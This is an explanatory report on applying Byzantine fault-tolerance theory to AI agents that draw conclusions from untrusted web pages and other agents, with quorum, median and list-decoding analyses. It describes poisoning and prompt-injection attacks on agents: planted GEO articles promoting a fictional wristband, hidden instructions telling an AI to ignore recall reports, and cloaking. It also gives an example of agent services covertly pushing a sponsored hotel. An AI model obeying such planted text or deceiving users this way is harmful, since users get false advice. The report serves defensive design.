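# Byzantine fault tolerance for AI agents that draw conclusions from untrusted sources

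## What it means for an agent's sources to be Byzantine

Byzantine fault tolerance is a branch of distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network. It deals with groups in which some members may lie, and its theorems give the number of liars a group can contain and still reach a sound joint decision. An AI agent, a program in which a language model searches, reads and acts over many steps, faces a similar problem when it relies on web pages, documents or other agents' reports. Anyone can publish a web page, and some people publish false ones on purpose. Researchers have begun to apply the theorems to agents. Intelligence analysis is also relevant because analysts have long checked whether seemingly separate reports come from the same source.

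In March 2026, Chinese television viewers saw a clear case of Byzantine sources. For the consumer-rights gala that the state broadcaster CCTV airs every 15 March, journalists arranged the launch of a fictional smart wristband, the Apollo-9, which supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and a non-invasive blood-glucose monitor. More than a dozen promotional articles went up on a platform called Liqing GEO, and within hours two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband, as Cheng reported in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026). GEO stands for generative engine optimization, which means writing web content so that AI systems find and repeat it. The China Media Project's *ai poisoning* (2026) reports that an industry insider did the work in one afternoon at CCTV's request, using AI-written reviews from fictional customers and praise from fictional experts. Three days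 later, several platforms were recommending the Apollo-9.

ByteDance said that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said that such tools do not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba may well be right, but a model that reasons correctly can still conclude from a dozen enthusiastic planted articles that people like the Apollo-9. Qing Xiao, who studies AI at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) that niche topics are easy targets because there is so little other material on them. No honest source had written about the Apollo-9, so the planted articles had no competition. Some users were still getting the recommendation a day after the broadcast had exposed it.

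### From a question to an answer

The simplest way to connect a language model to outside text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for the question and the model answers from them. The software typically fetches once, from a curated collection. A search agent does more of the retrieval itself. In the test environment that Bi, Wang and colleagues built for *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), the agent can search, scrape or answer. A search returns titles, addresses and timestamps but no page text. A scrape puts the text of one page into the model's context, the text it works from. An answer ends the run. The agent gets at most ten rounds, and it must choose which results to open based on little more than their titles.

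Commercial "deep research" products run the same loop tens or hundreds of times and produce a long report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) divides the work into four stages. In planning, the agent splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. In retrieval, it fetches pages. In evidence integration, it filters them, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts, and in report generation it writes up the result. A source is any page, document, feed or report that the agent reads as evidence for a claim. Fetching a bad source and believing it are separate failures, and most existing systems rely on the model's unstated sense of which sources look authoritative to decide what to believe.

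Hostile text reaches agents mainly through retrieval. The most common attacker in the literature publishes pages and waits for agents to find them. Another edits a forum comment or an encyclopedia entry on a page that agents already fetch often, and the edit can be as short as 13 words. A third gets a slot in the search results through an advertisement or a compromised search tool. What an agent reads early on shapes its later queries, so a false page can determine which other pages the agent sees. The false content can also spread to other agents that use the finished report as a source.

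In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) ranks the parties an agent deals with by how far it should trust their instructions: developer, then operator, then user, and last the environment (everything that comes back from tools and web pages). According to Chu, most implementations nevertheless treat material from the environment as highly trustworthy.

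### The generals

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines the divisions of an army camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. The loyal generals need a procedure that ensures, whatever the traitors do, that all loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one.

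If every general sends his opinion to all the others and follows the majority, a traitor can write "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another, so that the loyal generals count different votes. Suppose a commander gives an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander, or the commander is a traitor who told the two men different things. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack. But by the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who has heard "retreat" must retreat, so a treacherous commander can split the army. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* uses this case to prove the general result that, with ordinary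 unsigned messages, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal.

Two years before the story of the Byzantine generals was published, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) overturned the general assumption that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. Lamport later recalled noticing how much attention the dining philosophers problem got because it was told as a story, and wanting a story for this problem too. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might be offended.

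A Byzantine fault is a participant or an input that may behave in any way, including lying in coordination with others. Engineers often assume a much milder kind of fault, in which a broken computer may stop responding but never gives a wrong answer. In this report, n is the number of inputs to a decision, and f is the largest number of them that the designer assumes to be hostile.

Only part of the Byzantine generals problem applies to an agent reading the web. The generals' hardest problem is a traitor who tells different generals different things. A single agent reading ten pages meets the requirement of a common plan automatically, because it has no other agents to agree with. It still has to meet the other requirement, that a few liars should not be able to cause a bad decision. Conflicting messages become a problem again when several agents read the same address, because a web server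 can recognize an agent's requests and send it a different page from the one a human visitor gets. Luo and colleagues list this technique, called cloaking, as a possible attack, but found no study devoted to it among the 34 they reviewed.

### Ten pages about a recall

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a food supplement has been recalled, and the agent finds ten pages. One operator runs six of them and states on each that the product is safe. The other four report a recall. Two of these repeat a regulator's notice, one describes cases at a hospital, and one gives a laboratory's test result.

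A majority vote comes out six to four for "safe". A designer could instead set a quorum, meaning a number or set of inputs whose agreement is enough to accept a claim. With a quorum of six, the agent still tells the user that the supplement is safe. With a quorum of seven, it can accept neither claim and has to keep looking or admit that it does not know. That is better, but only until the operator puts up a seventh site. The designer also has to assume a value for f, the maximum number of hostile pages, because it cannot be measured. A designer who assumed f = 3 may have a valid theorem about ten pages of which at most three are hostile, but it does not apply here because six are hostile.

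The operator's six sites are Sybils, identities that a single party runs to look like many parties. A content farm is a group of sites under common control that publishes large volumes of cheaply written or generated text. Neither arises in the Byzantine generals problem, which has a fixed number of generals and assumes that whoever receives a message knows who sent it. Lamport and colleagues noted that in a real machine, the second assumption means fixed lines between processors, so that a faulty processor cannot impersonate a working one. The web has neither fixed lines nor a fixed number of sources.

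Corroboration is support for a claim from a further source that did not get it from the first. By that definition, the six "safe" pages do not corroborate one another, and neither do the two pages that repeat the regulator's notice. Each page has an evidence root, which is the original observation, document or author from which the page takes its claim. The ten pages have four roots: the operator, the regulator, the hospital and the laboratory. Counting roots instead of pages changes the result to three to one in favor of a recall.

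If the regulator acted because of the hospital's cases, its notice adds less than an independent finding would. The effective number of sources accounts for this overlap. It is the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For the six "safe" pages, it is about one. For the four recall pages, it is at most three, and lower if the regulator, the hospital and the laboratory relied on each other.

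Someone who already knows who runs each source can easily work all of this out. The agent sees only ten addresses and ten texts, and a competent operator will make the six texts look like the work of six people. Bi and colleagues called what tends to happen next the "corroboration trap". On average, the ten agents they tested became worse at recognizing bad evidence as the planted pages acquired ratings, certificates and user reports that seemed to support the claim.

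### Faulty sources and faulty readers

Byzantine sources can be agents as well as pages. Many systems now run several reader agents, model instances that each read sources and then report or vote on an answer. An attacker may control one of these agents, or it may malfunction. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) addresses such faults by having the receiving agent work out how much confidence to place in an answer, so that a hostile agent gains nothing by claiming to be certain.

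"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) already distinguishes faulty sources from faulty processors. Its closing sections discuss real computer systems, with missile defence as the example. Radar sites supply the data, and several computers process it and vote. Voting protects against a broken computer but not a broken radar, since every working computer will use the same bad reading. An important input therefore needs several separate input devices, so the system needs redundant radars as well as redundant processing sites.

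For a web agent, the pages correspond to the radars and the reader agents to the computers. Suppose three reader agents each read the ten recall pages, six of which are false, and report the majority claim. All three will report "safe", but their agreement adds no evidence because they all relied on the same false pages. If the false pages are removed and an attacker controls one reader instead, the other two readers outvote it. Adding readers therefore helps against a compromised reader but not against false pages.

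In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), five agents read the same manipulated feed, and a majority vote combined their verdicts. In a second arrangement, another model acted as judge and saw the original feed along with all five agents' reports, reasoning and stated confidence. The paper concludes that apparent consensus can hide gaps in the evidence behind a shared conclusion, and warns that a judge may mistake a coherent explanation for sufficient proof. The evidence in the attack was true, so a source can be Byzantine without containing any false statements.

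### Agreement and truth

A consensus protocol is a procedure that gets participants to agree on one value, without checking that value against the world. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) shows this in a simple form. Language-model agents exchange messages until they settle on a number, and none of them has a stake in which number it is. There is no right answer, so they succeed if they agree.

Lamport and colleagues called the requirement about bad plans hard to formalize, because one would have to define a bad plan, and they declined to try. They proposed a majority vote among the generals' opinions, and argued that a few traitors could swing it only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but it does not work for the supplement, which is under recall or is not, whatever most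 honest pages say. Ten honest bloggers who all remember last year's clean test will agree and be wrong. To get from agreement to truth, a designer has to add a premise about the world that no protocol supplies, for instance that honest sources are usually right and do not all make the same mistake.

*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) uses a controlled experiment to isolate the difference between reconciling reports and checking the record itself. The model must establish the state of an invented record, such as a warehouse's dispatch status. The record has two possible values, and the true one is chosen at random, so nothing the model learned in training can help. In ordinary reconciliation, the model gets three earlier reports and a warning that they may be stale or wrong, but no access to the record. Verification reads the record and writes down its value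 without relying on the model's judgment. If all three reports are wrong, reconciling them repeatedly will not reveal the true value, because none of them contains it.

Web agents rarely have a record of that kind to read. For the supplement, the closest equivalent is the regulator's recall list, and an agent learns more from it than from another twenty pages of commentary. The list is still a fallible source, because it can be out of date and omits any danger the regulator has not yet noticed.

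### False facts and planted instructions

Prompt injection is text in a source that a model follows as an instruction instead of treating as evidence. For example, one of the operator's six pages might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that instructs any AI system to disregard reports of a recall. A false fact is an ordinary sentence that is untrue, such as a claim that an independent laboratory found the supplement clean. People often confuse the two. The China Media Project, for example, describes the trade behind the Apollo-9 as "embedding hidden instructions", although the stunt as reported required only false articles.

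Much security work tries to make models keep instructions and data apart, or to detect instructions where they do not belong. Luo and colleagues point out that these defences have nothing to separate or detect when a page contains only claims, because the agent's whole job is to draw conclusions from claims. The poisoned pages that Bi and colleagues planted contained claims but no instructions.

False claims and injected instructions both count as Byzantine, since a Byzantine input may contain anything, but they affect a vote differently. A page with a false claim corrupts only one vote in ten. An injected instruction can change how the model reads the other nine pages if all ten are in its context together, so a single hostile page can be enough to corrupt the result. The natural remedy is to have the model answer from each source, or each small group of sources, without seeing the others,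 and then combine the answers with a fixed rule. A hostile page can then corrupt only its own group's answer. This also makes certified robustness possible, meaning a proof that the final answer keeps a stated quality whatever up to f hostile inputs contain. Separate reading doesn't reduce the number of hostile inputs, though, so the operator's six pages still produce six answers of "safe".

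## How many hostile inputs a vote can survive

In the simplest arrangement, one reader, such as an agent working alone, hears from all n sources, f of which are hostile, and accepts the most common answer. The hostile sources do the most damage by all giving the same false answer, which then gets f votes. If every honest source gives the true answer, the true answer gets n − f votes and wins when n − f > f. This requires n ≥ 2f + 1, so at most four of ten sources can be hostile.

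The page vote on the supplement recall fails this test. With six hostile pages, the agent would need at least thirteen pages, seven of them honest, and it has ten. If it found three more honest pages, the vote would go seven to six for a recall. The number f also has to include sources that are innocently wrong, such as a blogger who believed the operator and repeated the claim, because a wrong vote has the same effect on the count whether it comes from a mistake or a lie.

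*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that a cleverer way of counting votes doesn't help if the rule sees only the final answers, treats all voters alike and has no built-in preference for one answer. This holds even if the rule sometimes picks at random. With five voters, a rule that is right more often than not when two are corrupt must favor an answer with three votes over an answer with two. When three are corrupt, the false answer gets three votes, so the same rule favors it. In the paper's example, a travel assistant consults five commercial services, three of which have private instructions to recommend a sponsored hotel. The other two notice that the hotel has too few rooms for the group, but they are outvoted.

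The proof covers only rules that ignore the agents' reasons. *The Consensus Trap* also tests a procedure in which agents take turns adding a short passage to one shared answer, so an honest agent can write that the hotel is too small before the others have finished. Two honest agents can then make progress against three corrupt ones if their corrections together reduce the error by more than the corrupt agents increase it. The procedure recovered much of the lost accuracy on mathematics and logic puzzles, where anyone who reads a correction can check it. An agent can't verify a web page's claim that a laboratory found the supplement clean just by reading it, so there is less reason to expect the same recovery for such claims.

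A reader can also set a quorum, accepting a claim only if at least f + 1 sources make it. At most f sources are hostile, so at least one honest source makes any claim that passes. If n ≥ 2f + 1 and the honest sources all answer correctly, the correct answer is always the only one to reach the quorum.

### Pages that are missing or silent

An agent rarely hears from every source, because some pages time out, sit behind paywalls or block automated visitors. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) works out the worst case for a service that runs on n computers, f of them hostile, connected by an unreliable network. The hostile computers may never reply, so the service can't wait for more than n − f replies. But the f computers that haven't replied may be honest and slow, in which case all f hostile ones are among those that did. That leaves n − 2f honest replies against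 f hostile ones, and the honest replies are the majority only if n ≥ 3f + 1. An agent with ten sources can therefore tolerate at most three hostile ones.

A web agent can usually do better than this by retrying later. But the stricter threshold applies if an attacker can keep honest sites from responding, and Castro and Liskov noted that delaying an honest machine is generally easier than taking control of it. Honest pages may also be more likely to be missing, because a newspaper may block automated readers, while someone who wants agents to believe a false claim will let them all in.

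Some honest pages load but contain nothing relevant to the question. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) divided retrieved passages into useful honest ones, honest but uninformative ones, and malicious ones. They concluded that a robust answer is possible only if the useful honest passages outnumber the malicious ones. Otherwise, even a careful human could not answer from the passages alone.

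Suppose that three of the ten pages about the supplement are hostile, and five of the seven honest pages are shop listings that never mention a recall. The vote then goes three to two for "safe". If f of the n sources are hostile and u are honest but contribute nothing, because they are silent or did not load, the requirement becomes n ≥ 2f + u + 1. Here the agent would need at least twelve pages. Castro and Liskov's threshold, n ≥ 3f + 1, is the case u = f.

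A fixed quorum is safer than a simple vote in this situation. With f = 3, the quorum is four and neither claim reaches it, so the agent gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Lowering the quorum because few pages are relevant removes that protection, since the number of hostile pages has not fallen. Xiang and colleagues mostly assumed one malicious passage in ten in their experiments, partly to keep most questions answerable.

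The reader also has to recognize when two answers conflict, which is harder with sentences than with votes. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to answer from each document alone and a second model to flag contradictory pairs of answers. It then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If the flags are always right and fewer than half the documents are malicious, this set is exactly the honest documents. The theorem for fallible flags assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, that the error rates stay below certain limits, and that there are enough documents. A wrong flag between two honest documents splits the honest group, and a missed contradiction lets a malicious document join it. The flagging model scored about 91% on ordinary test pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. On the recall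 pages, the procedure would select the operator's six even with perfect flags, because they form the largest set that agrees.

### Facts that change

If a regulator announces a recall on Monday, only some honest pages will mention it by Tuesday. The others will still describe the product as safe, so their votes will support the operator's claim. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) analyzes the equivalent problem for data copied across many servers. A writer can't wait for every server to confirm a change, since some may never respond, so it updates only one quorum of servers. A later reader also queries a quorum, possibly a different one, and has to pick out the new value from outdated values and false ones.

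If the two quorums each contain q of the n servers, they share at least 2q − n. The reader accepts a value only if f + 1 servers return it with the same timestamp, and it takes the newest such value. Up to f of the shared servers may be faulty, so the quorums must share at least 2f + 1 servers to guarantee f + 1 correct copies of the new value. A quorum also can't be larger than n − f, or the faulty servers could block it by not responding. Setting q = n − f in 2q − n ≥ 2f + 1 gives n ≥ 4f + 1. With five servers, one of them faulty, each quorum has four members. Any two quorums then share at least three servers, and at least two of those are not faulty.

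Counting the servers a reader can't rely on gives the same number. In the worst case, f servers return false data, another f don't answer the reader, and a further f never received the update. The reader needs f + 1 good copies from the rest, so the total is 4f + 1 servers.

Digital signatures lower the requirement to n ≥ 3f + 1. If a server can't alter the data without detection, a single good copy is enough, so the overlap needs only f + 1 servers. Malkhi and Reiter called such data self-verifying, and their example is a store of certificates that link people to their encryption keys. A faulty server can't forge a certificate, but it can ignore an update and so hide the fact that a key has been stolen. Similarly, the operator couldn't forge a signed recall notice but could leave it off all six pages.

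A reader who doesn't know the f a system was built for can't apply a quorum of f + 1. The only alternative Malkhi and Reiter knew of was to take the most common answer, which requires n ≥ 5f. There must be at least as many servers with good copies of the new value (n − 3f) as servers giving false answers (f) and outdated servers (f) combined, with the newer timestamp breaking a tie. An agent that accepts whatever most pages say faces much the same problem when the facts have just changed.

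Malkhi and Reiter also allowed for failures that come in groups. Instead of choosing a number f, the designer can list sets of servers that might fail together, for example because they have the same administrator. For unsigned data, the requirement becomes that no four of these sets together include every server. The theorem doesn't help the designer compile the list, but if the list is correct, the operator's six pages would be one set and count as one failure, which amounts to counting evidence roots instead of pages.

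### Readers that must agree with each other

So far, a single reader has counted all the votes. The Byzantine generals threshold, n ≥ 3f + 1 with unsigned messages, applies when several participants each reach a decision and the honest ones must all reach the same one. Agreement is impossible with three generals and one traitor because a loyal lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. Lamport and colleagues extended this result to larger armies by having each of the three generals simulate several others.

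No procedure lets three generals cope with one traitor, and it follows that none lets six cope with two. If one did, three generals could run it by each acting as two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, which the procedure could handle, so the three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any procedure for f traitors among 3f generals. Lamport and colleagues also showed that getting the loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another is just as hard as getting them to agree exactly, because a commander could use one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat".

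Four generals can agree on an action despite one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions he now has. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones each hold two true versions and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they choose the same action. This takes nine messages, and extending the procedure to two traitors among seven generals takes 156.

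Lamport and colleagues gave a procedure that uses unforgeable signatures and works for any number of traitors. Lieutenants have to pass on the commander's signed order, so they can't misreport it, and they can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. The procedure guarantees that the loyal generals hold the same set of orders and, if the commander is loyal, that they follow his. It doesn't make traitors' opinions correct. If the generals use it to share what each has seen and then vote, loyal opinions still have to outnumber the others, which again requires n ≥ 2f + 1.

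For AI agents, the generals' threshold is therefore relevant to groups with no trusted central coordinator. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* studies such a group. Each agent scores its neighbors' answers, discards up to a set number, F, of those that score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The agents need enough links between them that discarding answers can't split the network into isolated parts.

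If one trustworthy program collects and counts all the answers, n ≥ 2f + 1 is enough even when the faulty agents are malicious. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design from the company Lyzr, reaches the same threshold but justifies needing 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1 by treating model errors as non-malicious. But the system itself gathers the outputs and selects the largest cluster, so it would not need 3f + 1 even if the errors were malicious. The assumption that errors are innocent and independent does matter for the paper's estimate of how often the vote goes wrong. Five agents that each err 5% of the time, independently, produce a wrong majority about 0.11% of the time, but that figure no longer applies if an attacker misleads all five with one page.

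| Situation | Sources required | Most hostile sources among ten |
|---|---|---|
| One reader hears every source | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 |
| One reader goes ahead after n − f replies | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Participants must agree among themselves, unsigned messages | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Changing data read through quorums, signed | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Changing data read through quorums, unsigned | n ≥ 4f + 1 | 2 |
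| The same, but the reader does not know f | n ≥ 5f | 2 |

The top row applies to a single agent reading the web if it receives every page and every honest page answers the question correctly. Each honest page that is missing or silent raises the number of pages the agent needs by one. Six hostile pages out of ten exceed the limit in every row.

### Averages that resist false numbers

When the answer is a number, honest sources rarely agree exactly, so a vote for the most common value may have no winner. Suppose seven laboratory websites list the supplement's lead content in micrograms per gram. The five honest ones give 4.6, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.3. The operator runs the other two, and both give 0.1.

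The ordinary mean of the seven values is 3.6, well below any honest laboratory's result. The median, the middle value when all seven are in order, is 4.9. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Discarding two from each end leaves 4.6, 4.9 and 5.0, whose mean is 4.83.

If at most f of n values are hostile, the median stays within the range of the honest values whenever n ≥ 2f + 1. At least f + 1 values are at or below the median and at least f + 1 are at or above it, so there is an honest value on each side. A trimmed mean that discards f values from each end also stays within the honest range. If a surviving value were below all the honest ones, the f values discarded from the low end would be hostile too, making f + 1 hostile values, which exceeds the limit.

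The breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of hostile values that can push it as far as the attacker likes. It is one in seven for the mean of seven values, three in seven for this trimmed mean, and four in seven for the median. If the operator also takes over the laboratory that reported 5.3 and changes its figure to 0.1, the trimmed mean drops to 3.2, while the median is 4.6.

That figure still comes from an honest laboratory, but it is the lowest of the four that remain. When the share of hostile inputs is below the median's breakdown point, an attacker can move the median only within the range of honest estimates. This offers little protection if those estimates differ by a factor of ten.

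Sources sometimes give a range instead of a single figure. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a method for combining ranges from instruments such as thermometers in a chemical plant. If at most f of n sources are wrong, the true value lies within at least n − f of the ranges. The method returns the interval from the smallest to the largest value that lies within at least n − f of the ranges.

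If each honest laboratory has a margin of 0.4 either way, the first reports 4.2 to 5.0 and the last 4.9 to 5.7. The operator's two sites both report 0 to 0.5. With f = 2, a value has to lie within five ranges, and the result is 4.9 to 5.0, which is narrower than any single laboratory's range. Assuming more hostile sources makes the answer less precise. With f = 3, a value has to lie within only four ranges, and the result widens to 4.8 to 5.3.

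Any range that doesn't touch the result must be wrong, which exposes both of the operator's sites. If the operator instead reported 3.5 to 4.6 on both, 4.6 would lie within five ranges, the result would widen to 4.6 to 5.0, and neither site would be exposed. The new result would also include 4.7, which can't be the true value because it lies within only three ranges. Marzullo accepted such values in order to return one unbroken interval.

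If the assumption about f holds, the true value is always inside the interval, which *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) confirmed with a machine-checked proof. If fewer than a third of the sources are hostile, the interval is never wider than some honest source's range. Between a third and a half, this holds only if the reader can rule out ranges that are too wide to be credible. A small change in the inputs can also make the result jump. If the operator's sites reported 3.5 to 4.59 instead of 3.5 to 4.6, the lower end would move from 4.6 back to 4.9. Rushby recommends a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the output.

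### Drawing ten pages from a large pool

All these methods take f as given. One way to choose it is to estimate how many hostile pages a sample will contain, based on the share of pages on the subject that are hostile. If an agent draws ten pages at random from a very large pool in which a fraction p is hostile, the chance of exactly k hostile pages is C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k pages out of ten. The honest pages have no majority if k is five or more. Summed over those values of k, the chance of this is about 3% when a fifth of the pool is hostile and about 37% when two-fifths is.

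Reading more pages helps when less than half of the pool is hostile. If 40% of the pool is hostile, a random sample of 100 pages lacks an honest majority only about 3% of the time. If more than half is hostile, a larger sample makes a hostile majority more likely.

Search results, however, are not a random sample, because a search engine picks pages for their relevance to the query and apparent authority, and attackers try to influence both. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who launches malicious sites and uses search engine optimization to push them into the top results. Very few web pages mention any particular supplement, so the hostile share of the whole web is almost no help in estimating the hostile share of ten results about that supplement. For example, every article about the fictional Apollo-9 wristband was false.

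Search ranking may also help the agent. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as evidence of reliability because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues had earlier chosen not to rely on ranking because attackers can manipulate it. Which view is right may depend on how many established sites a false page has to displace.

An agent can make the calculation valid by collecting a hundred results and drawing ten of them at random. The fraction p is then the hostile share of the hundred, but the agent still does not know p.

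### When most sources are hostile

If half or more of the sources are hostile, no method can reliably pick the right answer from the sources alone. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) explain why this is true for exactly half in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. The false data could be an exact copy of the true data, shifted by a large amount, and nothing in the data would show which half was real. A method can still return a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. They use this approach, called list-decodable learning, which they took from earlier work by Balcan and others.

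For a simple claim, the list is easy to make. Let α be the designer's lower bound on the share of the n sources that are honest and correct. The true answer then has at least αn votes, and at most 1/α different answers can have that many. If α is 0.4, at most two answers qualify, which in the recall example are "safe", with six pages, and "recalled", with four. An agent that reports both gives the user true and useful information but doesn't answer the question. The designer has to guess α, and a cautious guess makes the list longer. At α = 0.1, a single page is enough to qualify, so the operator could put six different reassuring stories on the list.

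Numerical data needs more care because the false values can lie anywhere. Charikar and colleagues' method works because false data can bias the result only slightly if it resembles the true data, and if it differs a lot, it forms a separate cluster that can have its own entry on the list.

The entries on a short list are only roughly right. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) calculated how long the list must be for greater accuracy when the honest data follows a bell curve, in any number of dimensions. To get one entry within ε standard deviations of the true mean, the list needs about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) entries, up to a constant factor in the exponent, where α is the honest fraction of the data. They proved that no method can do substantially better. If a quarter of the data is honest, and ignoring the constant, the exponent is about 2 for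 an error of one standard deviation and about 190 for a tenth of one, which makes the second list far too long to read. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions, which is a striking theoretical result.

A little trusted data can replace the long search for the right entry. In what Charikar and colleagues called the semi-verified model, most of the data is untrusted, but someone has carefully checked a few items, and the method uses those to choose from the list. The number of checked items needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list a thousand times longer needs only a fixed number of extra checks. For the two answers about the supplement, checking the regulator's own recall list once may be enough. The theorem requires the checked items to be genuine, so the agent has to reach the recall list by a route the operator does not control, rather than through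 a link on one of the ten pages.

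## How certificate authorities, network clocks and price feeds vote over untrusted inputs

Certificate authorities issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real example.com and not an impostor. They must constantly reach a trusted record by a route the attacker doesn't control, so they now check each website from several places and count the results. Some network clocks and the main services that supply prices to blockchains also vote over inputs they don't control. In the failures known so far, the counting rule mostly worked as its designers had promised. The failures came from how the voters were chosen or from an input they all shared.

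### Checking one website from five places

A certificate authority has to confirm that an applicant controls a domain before issuing a certificate for it. One common method is to give the applicant a random value, then fetch a page from the domain and check that the value appears there.

This works only if the request reaches the right machine. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to learn where to send traffic. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can reach, and other networks often accept the announcement without proof. An attacker who falsely announces a website's addresses can receive the authority's request, return the random value and obtain a certificate for someone else's site. *F-PKI* (2021) describes this attack and notes that Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit authority, has checked domains from several network locations since February 2020. In August 2024,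 the CA/Browser Forum (2024), where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted a ballot that extended this practice, called multi-perspective issuance corroboration, to every publicly trusted authority.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* currently requires a certificate authority to make its check from a primary location and repeat it from remote locations, called network perspectives. Since 15 June 2026 there must be at least four remote perspectives, and from 15 December 2026 at least five. If there are two to five, one may fail to confirm the primary result, and if there are six or more, two may fail. If more fail, the authority must not issue the certificate. For the first six months, from March 2025, authorities had to run the remote checks but could ignore the results.

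With four remote perspectives, an attacker has to divert the primary check and at least three of the remote ones, which is four of the five locations. Three would be enough to win a simple majority vote. A fifth remote perspective raises the number of locations the attacker must divert to five. A sixth adds nothing, because the rule then permits a second disagreement and four remote confirmations are still enough. Authorities can use such a strict quorum because an applicant who is wrongly refused can just try again. The rule sets no limit on retries, but confirmations from a failed attempt don't count toward the next one. Otherwise, an attacker able to divert only one location at a time could collect the confirmations over several attempts.

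The rule is also meant to make the perspectives independent. They must be at least 500 kilometers apart, and the remote ones that confirm the result must lie in the service regions of at least two Regional Internet Registries, which allocate internet addresses in different parts of the world. The perspectives can't share a cache of domain name lookups, since an attacker who corrupted it through one would mislead the others too.

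In *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (March 2026), Bonjean asked the Forum's members whether "two registries" meant two physical regions or addresses allocated by two registries. Dimitris Zacharopoulos recalled that the second was intended, partly because auditors could check it easily. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt replied that the aim had been geographic diversity, because connections between networks vary more with geography than with who allocated the addresses. The drafters had used registry regions to avoid defining a continent. Henry Birge-Lee, who has researched BGP attacks, agreed with Gable and reported finding that even perspectives rented from a single cloud provider take sufficiently different routes to protect against these attacks if they are physically spread out.

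Common ownership of the perspectives does little harm here because the attack works through routes. Common ownership does matter with a content farm, because six websites written by one operator are no more independent on six continents than in one building. A test of independence therefore has to match the attacker's method.

The Forum says only that the procedure "can improve protection" against what it calls equally-specific attacks, in which the attacker announces the same block of addresses as the real owner. Routers then choose between two routes, so some parts of the internet reach the owner and others reach the attacker, and distant perspectives are likely to get different results. If the attacker can announce a smaller block within the owner's, routers everywhere prefer the route to the smaller block, and all the perspectives may reach the attacker.

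Checking from several perspectives also can't help if the attacker has broken into the website itself, because every perspective will correctly report what is there. An AI agent that fetched a page from five places would have the same limitation. It could catch a diverted request, and perhaps some cloaking, but not a false page that the site serves to everyone.

### A clock that samples fifteen servers

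Computers set their clocks over the internet with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). An ordinary client typically relies on about four servers. Chronos, a more cautious client proposed in 2018, draws on hundreds. *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues, 2024) specifies a version, spelled Khronos, that runs alongside an ordinary client and takes over the clock if it detects an attack.

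At each poll, the client picks 15 servers at random from a local pool of about 500. It discards the lowest and highest thirds of the time readings and averages the middle five, provided they pass two tests. The five readings must lie within 50 milliseconds of one another, and their average must be close to the time the client expects from its own clock. If either test fails, the client draws another 15 servers. After three failures it enters "panic mode", in which it queries the whole pool, discards the top and bottom thirds and averages the rest without applying the tests.

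According to Rozen-Schiff and colleagues, this prevents an attacker from shifting the clock as long as fewer than two-thirds of the readings are false. This is consistent with the rule that a vote can't find the right answer when most voters are hostile, because the client only detects that something is wrong. Suppose nine of the 15 servers report a time one hour ahead. Trimming removes five honest readings from the bottom and five false ones from the top, which leaves one honest reading and four false ones. The honest reading is an hour behind the others, so the first test fails and the client can draw again.

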